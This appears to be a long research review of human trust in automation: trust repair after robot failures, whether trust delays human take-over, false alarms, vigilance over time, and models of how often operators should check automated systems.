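Trust in fetching bricks regained 8.6 of the 19.5 points it had lost, or 44%, and trust in counting regained 38% of its loss. But every student received the apology, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much trust would have returned without one.

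The apology mainly made the robot seem nicer. In the bricklaying task, ratings of its warmth, such as how friendly and communicative it was, returned to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of its competence fell from the 70s after the success to the low 50s after the failure, and recovered only to the low 60s. An average over all the questions therefore overstates how much the apology restored confidence in the robot's work.

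Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared refusals with and without an explanation in *When Robots Say No*. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that at one point refused to help for 30 seconds. The robot told half the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone evacuate. Among players given the evacuation explanation, trust on a scale from 1 to 10 fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and recovered to 7.89 by the end of the game. Among the others, it fell from 8.11 to 4.26 and recovered to 6.21.

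The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but 98% of the lost trust later returned, compared with 51% when the robot gave no explanation. Even 51% is more than returned after the apology in Naderi's experiment. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, however, the explanation made hardly any difference. Scores fell by 5.8 points with it and 6.4 points without it. The robot also had a good reason to refuse and had not malfunctioned, and an explanation may help less when a robot has simply made a mistake.

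Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared all four strategies after real errors, with apology and promise combined in one message. In each of 60 online trials, people chose whether to let a robot deliver medicine in a hospital on its own or steer it by hand. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. The researchers assumed that a person's trust is either high or low and used people's choices to estimate how likely it was to change after each event.

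| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person steers by hand | 0.14 | 0 |

A long explanation worked best for repairing low trust, but a denial worked best for preserving high trust. The researchers analysed only 16 people, so these differences are uncertain. Even if everyone had sent the robot every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the messages were equally common. Only some of these failures happened when trust was low, so the gap between 0.10 and 0.04 could come from two or three choices.

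The long explanations also mentioned remedies. One said that a smudge had confused the robot's cameras and that staff had cleaned the lens. The other said that a fix was under way. People may have regained trust because they believed the robot would work better, since the short explanations, which mentioned no remedy, did not repair trust.

In this model, the recovery of trust depends less on the robot's messages than on whether people send the robot again. When trust is low, they send it about half the time. The chance that trust becomes high through a success on any one trial is therefore about 0.485 × 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.076, so the average wait is 13 trials. Long explanations after failures shorten the wait to about 11 trials. If people sent the robot every time, the wait would be about 6 trials, even without explanations. Steering by hand never restores trust, because it doesn't show people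 how the robot would have performed.

Violette and colleagues describe a more direct remedy, which they call physical trust repair, in which the robot fails and then immediately completes the task. They note that it works best when the robot does it automatically. A delivery robot that went to the wrong room could then go to the right one, but a car that has just hit an obstacle cannot try again.

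Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with 240 people whose robot made three mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) reports that no strategy fully restored trust. Webb and colleagues point out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. This seems plausible because the explanation in their own game took several ratings to show its benefit. Esterwood and Robert's study therefore does not show that trust would have stayed low if the robot had then worked without mistakes for a long time.

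Promises carry an extra risk. *WSM-Aware HRI*, a 2026 paper on robot failures, describes research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler kinds of repair. The paper also cites experiments in which denial did worse than no repair, which contradicts the delivery model. The results may differ because people in the delivery task could not check the robot's excuses, such as having received the wrong room details. A denial should work less well when people can see that the robot was at fault.

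*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) suggests further reasons why results conflict, including differences between people, how busy they are, how often the system attempts a repair and when researchers measure trust. The timing of measurement could explain much of the conflict. For example, researchers who had stopped Webb's game just after the refusal would have concluded that explanations barely help.

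### Should trust return if the fault remains?

An apology can raise a person's trust in a system without making the system more reliable. If their trust matched the system's reliability after the failure and nobody has fixed the fault, an apology that raises trust leaves them trusting the system too much.

In the delivery experiment, people earned 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it by hand. Sending a robot that succeeds 75% of the time earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, 17.5 fewer than steering by hand. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match manual delivery. Leaving aside the effort of steering, people who distrusted the robot did better to steer it by hand, and a message that won back their trust would have lowered their scores.

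Trust should return once the cause of the failure is gone, as it would be if staff really had cleaned the lens. It should also largely return after a rare, random error that is a poor guide to how the system will perform next. In *Robot*, a University of Michigan School of Information news release about the three-mistake study, Esterwood warns that people may never give an improved robot the chance to show that it has improved. They would then miss the benefit of the improvement, and a truthful message about the repair could help.

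Many failures lie between these cases because the fault remains but affects only some situations. The car in Ulm would presumably malfunction again beside the next large white truck. A driver who knows this can trust the car on an empty road and take more care near trucks, which is better than trusting it equally everywhere or not at all. An explanation can help drivers make this distinction, but an apology contains no information about when to take care. An average trust rating doesn't show whether drivers made the distinction, so the quick recovery in Ulm might mean either that their trust was well calibrated or that they had stopped worrying about the fault.

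An explanation also has to be correct. In *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 people, incorrect explanations led participants to rate a car's driving ability lower, even though it drove identically. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that shift blame away from a robot that is at fault, even though these denials preserved trust.

Designers could manipulate trust without making any false statement. Freel and colleagues warn that a developer could make a system seem more reliable than it is by ordering its outputs so that a session ends with successes. Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for enough trust for people to keep working with the robot, because fully restoring it may lead to overtrust. Esterwood advises that robots should master a new task before they try to repair trust.

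## Does trusting a system make people slower to take over from it?

Those who worry about winning back too much trust assume that people who trust a system are worse at stepping in when it fails. The usual explanation is that they check the system less often, so they notice a failure later and take over later.

Each step needs its own evidence. To show that trust reduces checking, an experimenter has to change people's trust without changing the system, then record where they look. If the system also improves, people may check it less because there is less to find. To show that less checking delays detection, the experimenter needs failures that people can discover only by looking. Late detection of a silent failure means a late take-over almost by definition, but if an alarm sounds, someone who has not been checking may still learn of the failure at once.

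Trust could still slow that person by making them wait for the system to act. Some drivers who hit the garbage bag in Victor's track experiments said they had done this. Trust and slow responses may also have a common cause, since a long run without failures raises trust, bores people and gives them no practice at taking over. This makes the correlation between miles driven and reaction time in road tests ambiguous.

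### Comparing people with themselves

In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024), Natalie Griffiths and colleagues used a simulated air traffic control task to look for the effect of trust. Students accepted aircraft entering their sector and handed off those leaving it. An automated system found and resolved conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. When it missed one, the students had to notice and resolve the conflict themselves. From time to time, they rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation.

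When a student's trust rose above their own average, they responded more slowly to the next missed conflict, but only if their average trust was at or above the average for the whole sample. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, reports a delay of 9.79 s for each point of trust.

The analysis splits trust into two parts. The between-person part is how far a student's average rating is from the sample's average. The within-person part is how far the student's ratings just before a failure are from that student's own average. Leaving aside an adjustment for each student's usual speed, the model is:

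response time = constant + b₁ × between + b₂ × within + b₃ × between × within

The last term allows a rise in trust to have a larger effect on people who are trusting in general. Suppose a student's average trust is 6, the same as the sample's, and her last two ratings before a failure are 7 and 8. The between-person part is 0 and the within-person part is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5. If the 9.79 s applies to someone of average trust, the model predicts she will take 1.5 × 9.79 = 14.7 s longer to respond than at her usual level of trust.

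Comparing different people would give weaker evidence. Suppose one student rates her trust at 8 and takes 40 s to respond, while another rates his at 4 and takes 25 s. Trust may have slowed the first student, or she may be poor at spotting conflicts and trust the system because it spots them better than she does. The two may also use the scale differently, so that her 8 means the same as his 6. Comparing a student with herself largely removes these explanations, because her skill, personality and use of the scale change much less over a session than they differ between students.

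Comparing each student's trust with her own average does not rule out every other explanation, because the researchers measured trust but did not control it. Anything else that changed during the session could have affected both trust and speed. The average itself may also be a problem. If the team calculated it from all the ratings in the session, as they did in the later paper, it includes ratings made after the failure. If a slow response ended with two aircraft too close together and this lowered the student's later ratings, her average would fall, and her trust before the failure would look unusually high. Slow responses would then seem to follow high trust even if trust had no effect on speed.

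### The follow-up

In the 2025 experiment, 204 students each worked through three half-hour scenarios. Half used the same automation as before, which resolved a conflict by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The other half used a less automated system, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, and the student had to judge which would not. Both systems handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six. The students rated their trust from 1 to 10 every three minutes.

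Students with the more automated system took 12.1 s longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, and they trusted their system considerably more. But trust did not predict response time once Griffiths and colleagues took the type of automation into account. More trusting students were no slower than others, and students were no slower when their own trust rose. The higher degree of automation may therefore have raised trust and slowed responses without the trust causing the delay.

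The original result did not recur, even among the 102 students who used the same automation as before. Instead, across both systems, students performed better when their own trust was higher. For each point of increase in trust, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict that the system had missed. This figure comes from a logistic model, so it should apply to the odds: a student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 84% when their trust was one point higher.

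Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may rise as people learn to predict what the automation will do. A student who has worked out which pairs of aircraft the system should highlight can trust it more and still notice when a highlight is missing. That would be calibrated trust, and there is no reason for it to slow anyone down. A trust rating of 8 could come from this student or from one who has stopped checking the system, so the same rise in trust could go with better performance in one experiment and worse in another.

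Chance may also have contributed. For workload, fatigue, trust and engagement in the task, the researchers each time estimated a between-person effect, a within-person effect and an interaction, on both speed and accuracy. About one of these 24 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Four were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could explain the one for trust.

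Workload and fatigue ratings were also related to performance differently in the two experiments. In the follow-up, students missed more conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average. In the first experiment, workload had no effect, and students who were usually less tired than others responded faster as they became more tired. Students in the follow-up had spent an hour judging conflicts beforehand and reported more fatigue and workload than those in the first experiment. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that the extra hour explains the different results, because the two samples were equally fast and accurate.

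Speed alone is also a doubtful measure, because a conflict that a student never resolves has no response time. If students resolved more conflicts when their trust was higher, but resolved the extra ones late, their average response would be slower even though they were doing better.

### Changing people's trust

Experiments that change trust directly avoid many of these problems. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave one group information that promoted trust in a level 3 car and another group information that lowered it. All 40 participants then took a 17-minute simulated motorway drive in the same car.

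The group with promoted trust looked less at the road and more at a task unrelated to driving. When they had to take over to avoid a collision, they took 1.15 s longer on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were the same size, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in fifty.

This is the best evidence for the chain, because checking and take-over both changed in the expected direction while the car stayed the same. But drivers who have just heard about a system's weaknesses also know more about what can go wrong, and might watch the road for that reason rather than because they trust the system less. Information about limits made little difference in Victor's track experiments, where reminders already kept drivers' eyes on the road. Perhaps it helps mainly when drivers would otherwise look away, which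 would fit the idea that trust affects take-over by changing how much drivers check.

Payre and colleagues (2016) gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with a simulated automated car, then put them in an emergency where they had to take over. Drivers who trusted the car more reacted more slowly after simple practice, but there was no such correlation after elaborate practice. Better practice may stop trust from slowing people down, but the study measured trust without changing it, so other differences between drivers could explain the results. With about 35 drivers in each group, a correlation could also easily appear in only one group by chance.

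In *Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems* (2014), Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues varied students' trust in the automation by changing how often it failed. The students searched for a mirrored letter L on one screen while an automated vehicle followed a winding line on another. When the automation failed, it stopped steering for ten seconds, and the student had to steer with the arrow keys.

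In the second of two experiments, 38 students first supervised the vehicle for four and a half minutes with no alarm. The automation failed once for some students and five times for the others. Those who saw one failure trusted the automation more than those who saw five. After an alarm was introduced, they also responded more slowly to its first true alert.

An alarm should make earlier checking less important, so this result suggests that trust can also delay people after an alert. However, the students who had seen five failures also had four more chances to practise taking over. People tend to respond faster after their first take-over, so the extra practice could explain the difference. By the last alert, the two groups no longer differed significantly in trust or speed. This fits either explanation, because everyone had practised more by then.

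Pan and colleagues (2023) examined trust, vigilance and take-over together in drivers who had experienced a system failure. Violette and colleagues cite this study to support their own finding that successes restore perceived reliability. If trust slows take-over by making drivers check the system less, then drivers would become slower to take over as their trust returned.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

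People's trust ratings often fail to predict what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four tasks at once, such as tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was either 70% or 90% reliable.

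Before the trials, the aviators answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they answered another about this system. Neither score predicted how long they used the automation, how often they switched it on themselves or whether they followed prompts. They switched it on more often for tracking and resource management than for the other two tasks, and they followed prompts more often when their workload was high. The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much they used it.

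Trust and self-confidence helped to predict use of the automation in Lee's simulated plant, but Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence. A pilot with four tasks to do at once may also hand one over to a system she doubts, because she would otherwise have to neglect that task.

The experiment is too small to rule out a useful relationship. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The experiment also measured how much the aviators used the automation, but trust is supposed to slow take-over by making people check the automation less. Using the automation more did not lower the aviators' workload ratings, which Ranes and colleagues take as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring it. If so, an aviator could leave a task to the automation for the whole trial and still be ready to take it back.

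Even if every step in the chain is real, the overall relationship between trust and take-over time may be weak. Suppose that trust has a correlation of −0.4 with checking, checking has a correlation of −0.4 with detection time, and detection time has a correlation of 0.7 with take-over time. If trust acts only through these steps and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply:

(−0.4) × (−0.4) × 0.7 = 0.11

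An experimenter would need about 620 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11. The assumed values are invented, but not especially small for psychology. Small studies that find no link between trust ratings and take-over time are therefore weak evidence against the chain. A correlation this small would also make a trust rating a poor predictor of how quickly a particular driver will respond.

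### Distrust of the automation and distrust of the alarm

Whether distrust makes people faster or slower to take over depends on what they distrust. Someone who doubts the automation has a reason to watch it more closely and step in earlier. But people who have stopped trusting the alarm after a series of false alarms have a reason to hesitate when it sounds, and they respond more slowly to a real one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

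In their first experiment, Maehigashi and colleagues asked 40 students to rate the automation and the alarm separately, from 1 to 7. The alarm was a flashing red frame around the search task. It flashed for every failure in one trial and for only half of the failures in another. In a third trial, it flashed for every failure but also gave as many false alarms as real ones.

| Alarm's behaviour | Trust in the alarm | Trust in the automation | Response to the last true alert |
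| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed half the failures | Lower | Lower | No significant change |
| Gave false alarms | Lower | No significant change | Slower |

The table compares each faulty alarm with one that worked perfectly. Misses and false alarms lowered trust in the alarm about equally, but only false alarms slowed the response. So even knowing that someone has low trust in the alarm isn't enough to predict what they will do.

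The difference makes sense given what the students could infer from each alarm. When the alarm missed some failures but never gave false alarms, every flash meant a real failure, so there was no reason to hesitate. But the automation might have failed while the frame was dark, so the students had reason to watch the vehicle themselves. When the alarm never missed a failure but gave as many false alarms as true ones, they could rely completely on a dark frame, but a flash meant a real failure only half the time. It was then sensible to look at the vehicle before touching the keys, even though this delayed their response when the failure was real.

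A missed alert also lowered trust in the automation, even though the automation failed equally often in every trial. Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that the students confused their trust in the two systems. Students who had to find failures themselves may instead have seen more clearly how badly the automation was doing. More frequent automation failures lowered trust in the automation but not in the alarm. In this experiment, though, students with the less reliable automation were not significantly faster to respond to the last true alert.

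Most drivers don't think of the steering software and the take-over request as separate systems, so a questionnaire that asks how much they trust "the car" combines the two. A driver who gives a low rating because the car once drifted out of its lane might watch the road and respond quickly to a take-over request. Another who gives the same rating because the car keeps requesting take-overs for no visible reason might respond slowly. If both are in the same experiment, the effects of their distrust could cancel out.

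False alarms are also hard to avoid when real failures are rare. Suppose a car needs its driver once in every 1,000 minutes, and its warning system detects 99% of these cases but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. Over 1,000 minutes, it would give on average 0.99 true alerts and 9.99 false ones, so about 9% of its alerts would be true. If the car improved so that it needed the driver a tenth as often, but the warning system stayed the same, that share would fall to about 1%. The driver would then have good reason to trust the automation more and the alarm less, and both changes could delay the next take-over.

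## How do response and trust change with the time since the last failure?

Drivers go longer between take-overs when an automated car needs them less often. The longer gap could itself make them slower to respond, because they stop expecting a failure or forget how to deal with one. This effect is hard to test because lengthening the gap usually also changes how long people have been watching or how much of the system they have seen.

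### Four quantities that are easy to mix up

Suppose a control-room operator starts work at 8:00. The automation fails at 9:00 and again at 11:30. She had already supervised it for 200 hours in earlier shifts and met three failures. At noon, her history looks like this:

- The time since the last failure is 30 minutes.
- Her time on watch, meaning how long she has been monitoring without a proper rest, is 4 hours.
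- The number of failures she has met is 5.
- Her total experience with the system is 204 hours.

The time since the last failure is separate from an operator's time on watch. A lunch break resets only her time on watch, while another failure resets only the time since the last failure and leaves her as tired as before.

Each quantity also points to a different cause. A long time on watch tires people and lets their attention drift. Experiencing failures gives them practice and shows them that the system can go wrong. Total experience makes them familiar with the system and, if it has mostly worked, confident in it. If the time since the last failure has an effect of its own, the reason is probably that memory of the failure fades or that people treat recent events as the best guide to what will happen next.

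Many experiments give each person a single failure, either early or late in a session, so there is no earlier failure to measure time from. People who get the failure late have watched for longer and have also seen the system succeed more often. These experiments can show that people respond worse later in a session, but they can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of growing confidence in the system.

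### A second failure within moments

When failures come in quick succession, people are slower to respond to the second. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016), 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions. According to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the participants were students aged 18 to 39, and the displays resembled those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, then one of three engines.

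Psychologists call this delay cognitive lock-up, because people stay absorbed in the first problem and are slow to turn to the next. Students with better working memory and sustained attention responded faster to both failures, and their advantage was larger for the second. This may be because the second failure requires people to drop the first problem, or keep it in mind, while they take up the new one.

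The study's design leaves the size of the delay somewhat uncertain. If the autopilot always failed before the engine, part of the delay could arise because an engine failure is harder to spot on the display. The results on ability don't rule this out, because a harder failure might also favour people with better attention. Swapping the order of the failures for half of the students would have shown whether the type of failure contributed to the delay.

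The effect of lock-up should fade quickly as the time between failures grows. If the first failure takes 30 s to deal with and a second starts after 10 s, a person who finishes with the first before looking up responds to the second at least 20 s late. If the second starts after a minute, the first has already been dealt with, so lock-up adds no delay.

### The first failure and later ones

Once people have dealt with one failure, they usually handle the next one better. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over about a second faster the second time. The difference can be much larger when people have to find the failure themselves.

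In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students had heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. During practice, the aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults for half of the students, and worked perfectly for the others. In the 100-minute session that followed, it handled the first nine faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth or the thirteenth.

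The results are easiest to follow when ordered by how many silent failures each student had experienced. The times in the table are based on the assumption that the faults were evenly spaced.

| Silent failure | Students' practice | Time since the previous one | Share who missed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Perfect aid | None before | 80% |
| Second | Perfect aid | About 20 minutes | 22.2% |
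| Third | Aid with failures | More than an hour | 18.2% |
| Fourth | Aid with failures | About 20 minutes | 18.2% |

Almost all the improvement came between the first failure and the second (the first-failure effect). The time since the last failure seems to have mattered much less, since students who had gone over an hour without a failure did as well as those who had had one 20 minutes earlier. But each percentage comes from only about ten students, so 80% is roughly eight people and 22.2% is roughly two.

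The effect of a first failure also depends on how the aid fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people diagnosed faults in another process-control simulation. The aid was perfect for several trials, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. The experiment stopped at the first failure, so it can't show how much people would have learned from that failure.

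Some people keep using an automated system after it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Riley in which students could let an automated system decide whether a character was a letter or a number. The share of students who used the system did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the test with pilots, a third of them kept using the system the whole time it was failing. They may still have checked its answers more carefully.

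### A test of the interval

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) came closest to directly testing the effect of time since the last failure. It used the same kind of spacecraft simulation with 88 engineering students. The aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. To verify a diagnosis, the student had to click on gauges, each of which stayed visible for 10 s.

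At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. For half of the students this was its first error. The others had already seen it make one at the very start. Before the final error, some students in each half had received five correct diagnoses over 30 minutes, and others had received 20 over two hours.

| Wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
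| --- | --- | --- |
| The aid's first error | 6 of 22 followed it | 3 of 22 followed it |
| The aid's second error | 0 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

The length of the correct run had no significant effect on whether students followed the wrong advice, but the number of failures clearly did. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen an error followed it, compared with two of the 44 who had. Among students who had seen an error, two more followed the wrong advice after the longer run than after the shorter one, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. Among students who had not seen an error, more did so after the shorter run.

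The groups were too small to show that the gap is harmless. With two errors in a group of 22 people, the true error rate after two hours could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. An experimenter would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15%.

The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because students with a longer gap had watched longer and seen more successes. No published experiment appears to have varied the time since the last failure while holding the other three quantities constant. A small change to this design would come close. Everyone could watch for two hours, with the final failure at the end and the first failure after 10 minutes for some people and 90 minutes for others. The gap would then be 110 or 30 minutes, while time on watch, number of failures and total experience would be the same for everyone.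 The groups would still differ in how long the aid had worked before it first failed, which may affect how much that failure surprises people.

Trust changed with time much more visibly than behaviour did. Students who saw an error at the start lost trust sharply and still trusted the aid less after 30 minutes and five correct diagnoses. Their trust rose over the next ten diagnoses, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 successes made up for the single failure. But these students never came to trust the aid as much as those who had seen no error, as Reichenbach and colleagues point out in an earlier account of the same experiment. The second error lowered trust less than the first.

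Over the two hours, students who had seen the early error checked 97.4% of the gauges they needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others checked 92.0%. Neither figure changed significantly from one half-hour to the next, even as trust returned. Trust ratings are therefore a doubtful way to judge whether people are becoming careless again, at least over a couple of hours.

However, both groups checked nearly everything, so the figures could not vary much. They had also passed a 45-minute test of manual fault diagnosis. Most importantly, the alarm signalled when to check, whereas a driver watching an empty road has no such prompt.

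### After a long faultless run

People who have to keep watching a system without a prompt often get worse at noticing problems within half an hour. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested this with a flight simulation where people tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored an automated engine display. The automation failed once in a 30-minute session, and more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

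Time alone did not cause the decline, because people who had only the engine display to monitor detected the failure equally well at both times. Consistent with this, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and these people had no manual tasks.

But a third group, who were given a simple visual vigilance task, also did worse late in the session. Such tasks are usually dull and leave people with little to think about. Competing work and boredom may therefore both cause the same decline, while a single task complicated enough to stay interesting does not.

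In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee et al., 2018), people watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, the share of hazards they detected fell sharply, and they responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, so they were not simply relaxing.

The drivers got worse even though they kept meeting hazards. This is the opposite of the first-failure effect, and it suggests that time on watch can outweigh what people learn from earlier events. A person needs to learn only once that the system can miss something, but has to sustain attention for the whole drive. A rest would probably help restore attention without teaching the person anything about the system's failures.

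Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied a longer period. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated displays, and the researchers tested how well they detected a single automation failure over three sessions. Detection fell as people gained experience with the system, and it was poorer with more reliable systems and with displays that took more mental effort to monitor. If people rested between sessions, the fall is more likely due to growing experience than to tiredness.

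Trust rose as reliability increased. In the dissertation behind this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported more trust and confidence monitored worse overall. Trust may have led them to check less, but reliability could have affected trust and monitoring separately.

What people see between failures may matter as much as the time between them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People detected far fewer automation failures when reliability was constant. The alternating system may have kept people watching because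 a period of low reliability was never more than ten minutes away, or because they learned that high reliability would not last.

Manzey and Bahner found no comparable decline over sessions of up to two hours. Bahner's students had to look for silent failures without a prompt, yet while the aid was working correctly, they checked the gauges as often late in the session as at the start. One difference is that they had to repair a fault in the life-support system about every seven minutes. These faults were not failures of the aid, but they kept the students working with the gauges. Monitoring may deteriorate fastest when the process and its automation are both running well.

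### When the system gets slightly worse

A person can notice a failure, but sometimes an aid just starts making a few more mistakes than before, which can be detected only by counting the errors.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty people checked an aid's decisions about scratches on smartphone screens. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. During the next 100 trials, they pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without any announcement.

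The researchers estimated the loss of reliability at which half of such people would have pressed the button.

| Trials since monitoring began | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The thresholds fall partly because of how Tan and colleagues count reports. Someone who has pressed the button by trial 60 still counts as having pressed it at trial 100, so the total can only rise. The table therefore doesn't show that people became more sensitive as they watched.

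The 90% aid made an error once in ten trials on average, compared with once in four for the 75% aid, and people using it needed a larger loss of reliability before they reported one. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as chance. But people with the 75% aid were also quicker to report a loss that had not happened. In the fitted model, a typical person's chance of making a false report by trial 100 was 31% with the 75% aid and 9% with the 90% aid. When reliability did fall by 10 points, the chance of a report was above 90% with either aid.

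So people judged the better aid more accurately, even though they were more reluctant to say it had got worse. The statistical reason is that the better aid's error count varies less by chance. The number of errors in 100 trials has a standard deviation of 3.0 for the 90% aid and 4.3 for the 75% aid. A fall of 5 points adds five errors per 100 trials to either aid, so someone keeping count can detect the change more easily in the 90% aid.

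### Why checking less can be reasonable

People who check a system less after it has run for a long time without failing may be responding sensibly to what they have seen. Checking takes time and attention from other work, and the more rarely a system fails, the less often a check reveals a fault.

Suppose an operator checks a system every *T* minutes. Each check costs *c*, and each minute of undetected failure costs *k*. She believes that the system fails *r* times per minute. Her checks then cost *c*/*T* per minute. A failure can start at any moment between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before she finds it and costs *kT*/2. Altogether:

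cost per minute = c/T + rkT/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(kr))

Suppose each check carries a penalty of 1 and each minute of undetected failure a penalty of 2. If the operator expects one failure an hour, *r* is 1/60 per minute and the best interval between checks is √60 = 7.7 minutes. If she expects one every four hours, the best interval is √240 = 15.5 minutes. Her average delay in discovering a failure doubles from 3.9 to 7.7 minutes, even though she checks at the best interval in both cases.

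The same formula shows how an operator's checking could change the longer the system runs without failing. Suppose her initial belief is equivalent to having seen one failure in one hour, and she then estimates the failure rate by dividing failures by hours.

| Faultless time so far | Expected failures | Best interval (min) | Average delay (min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1 hour | 7.7 | 3.9 |
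| 3 hours | 1 in 4 hours | 15.5 | 7.7 |
| 15 hours | 1 in 16 hours | 31.0 | 15.5 |

If the system fails after three faultless hours, her record becomes two failures in four hours. The best interval between checks drops from 15.5 to 11.0 minutes and returns to 15.5 only after another four faultless hours. A reasonable operator would therefore check more often after a failure and then gradually less often, a pattern that people often describe as forgetting.

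For this operator, however, the time since the last failure has no effect of its own, because her estimate depends only on the number of failures and the total hours. Two colleagues who have each seen two failures in ten hours should check equally often, even if one saw the last failure nine hours ago and the other five minutes ago. The time since the last failure does matter if the failure rate can change, for instance because a part wears out or an engineer updates the software, since recent hours are then better evidence than old ones.

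Someone who thinks the rate can change should also never relax completely. If the operator kept her initial belief but counted only the last two hours, her estimate could not fall below one failure in three hours, and her interval would never exceed 13.4 minutes. This might explain why people with the alternating system did better in the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, since they had learned that ten good minutes were a poor guide to the next ten.

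### When a failure has a deadline

By contrast, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* finds that the best way to sample the displays in a flight simulation with one automated task is the same however reliable the automation is. The model assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention, and by this measure, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than necessary.

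A deadline would produce a result like this. Suppose a failure does damage *L* unless someone catches it within *D* minutes, and no damage if they do. An operator who checks every *T* minutes, with *T* no shorter than *D*, catches a fraction *D*/*T* of the failures. Her total cost is:

cost per minute = c/T + rL(1 − D/T) = rL + (c − rLD)/T

If *rLD* is larger than *c*, she does better the more often she checks, up to once every *D* minutes. Checking more often than that gains nothing, because she already catches every failure in time. If *rLD* is smaller than *c*, she does best not to check at all. With *c* = 1, *L* = 100 and *D* = 5, she should check every five minutes whether she expects one failure an hour or one in four hours. She should stop altogether only when she expects fewer than one in about 8.3 hours.

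The first formula fits a slow leak that wastes more gas every minute, while the second fits an obstacle on a motorway, where the driver has a deadline of a few seconds. If the car has a good record, it still makes no sense for her to look up every half minute instead of every ten seconds, because both intervals are far too long. She therefore either watches nearly all the time or relies on the car.

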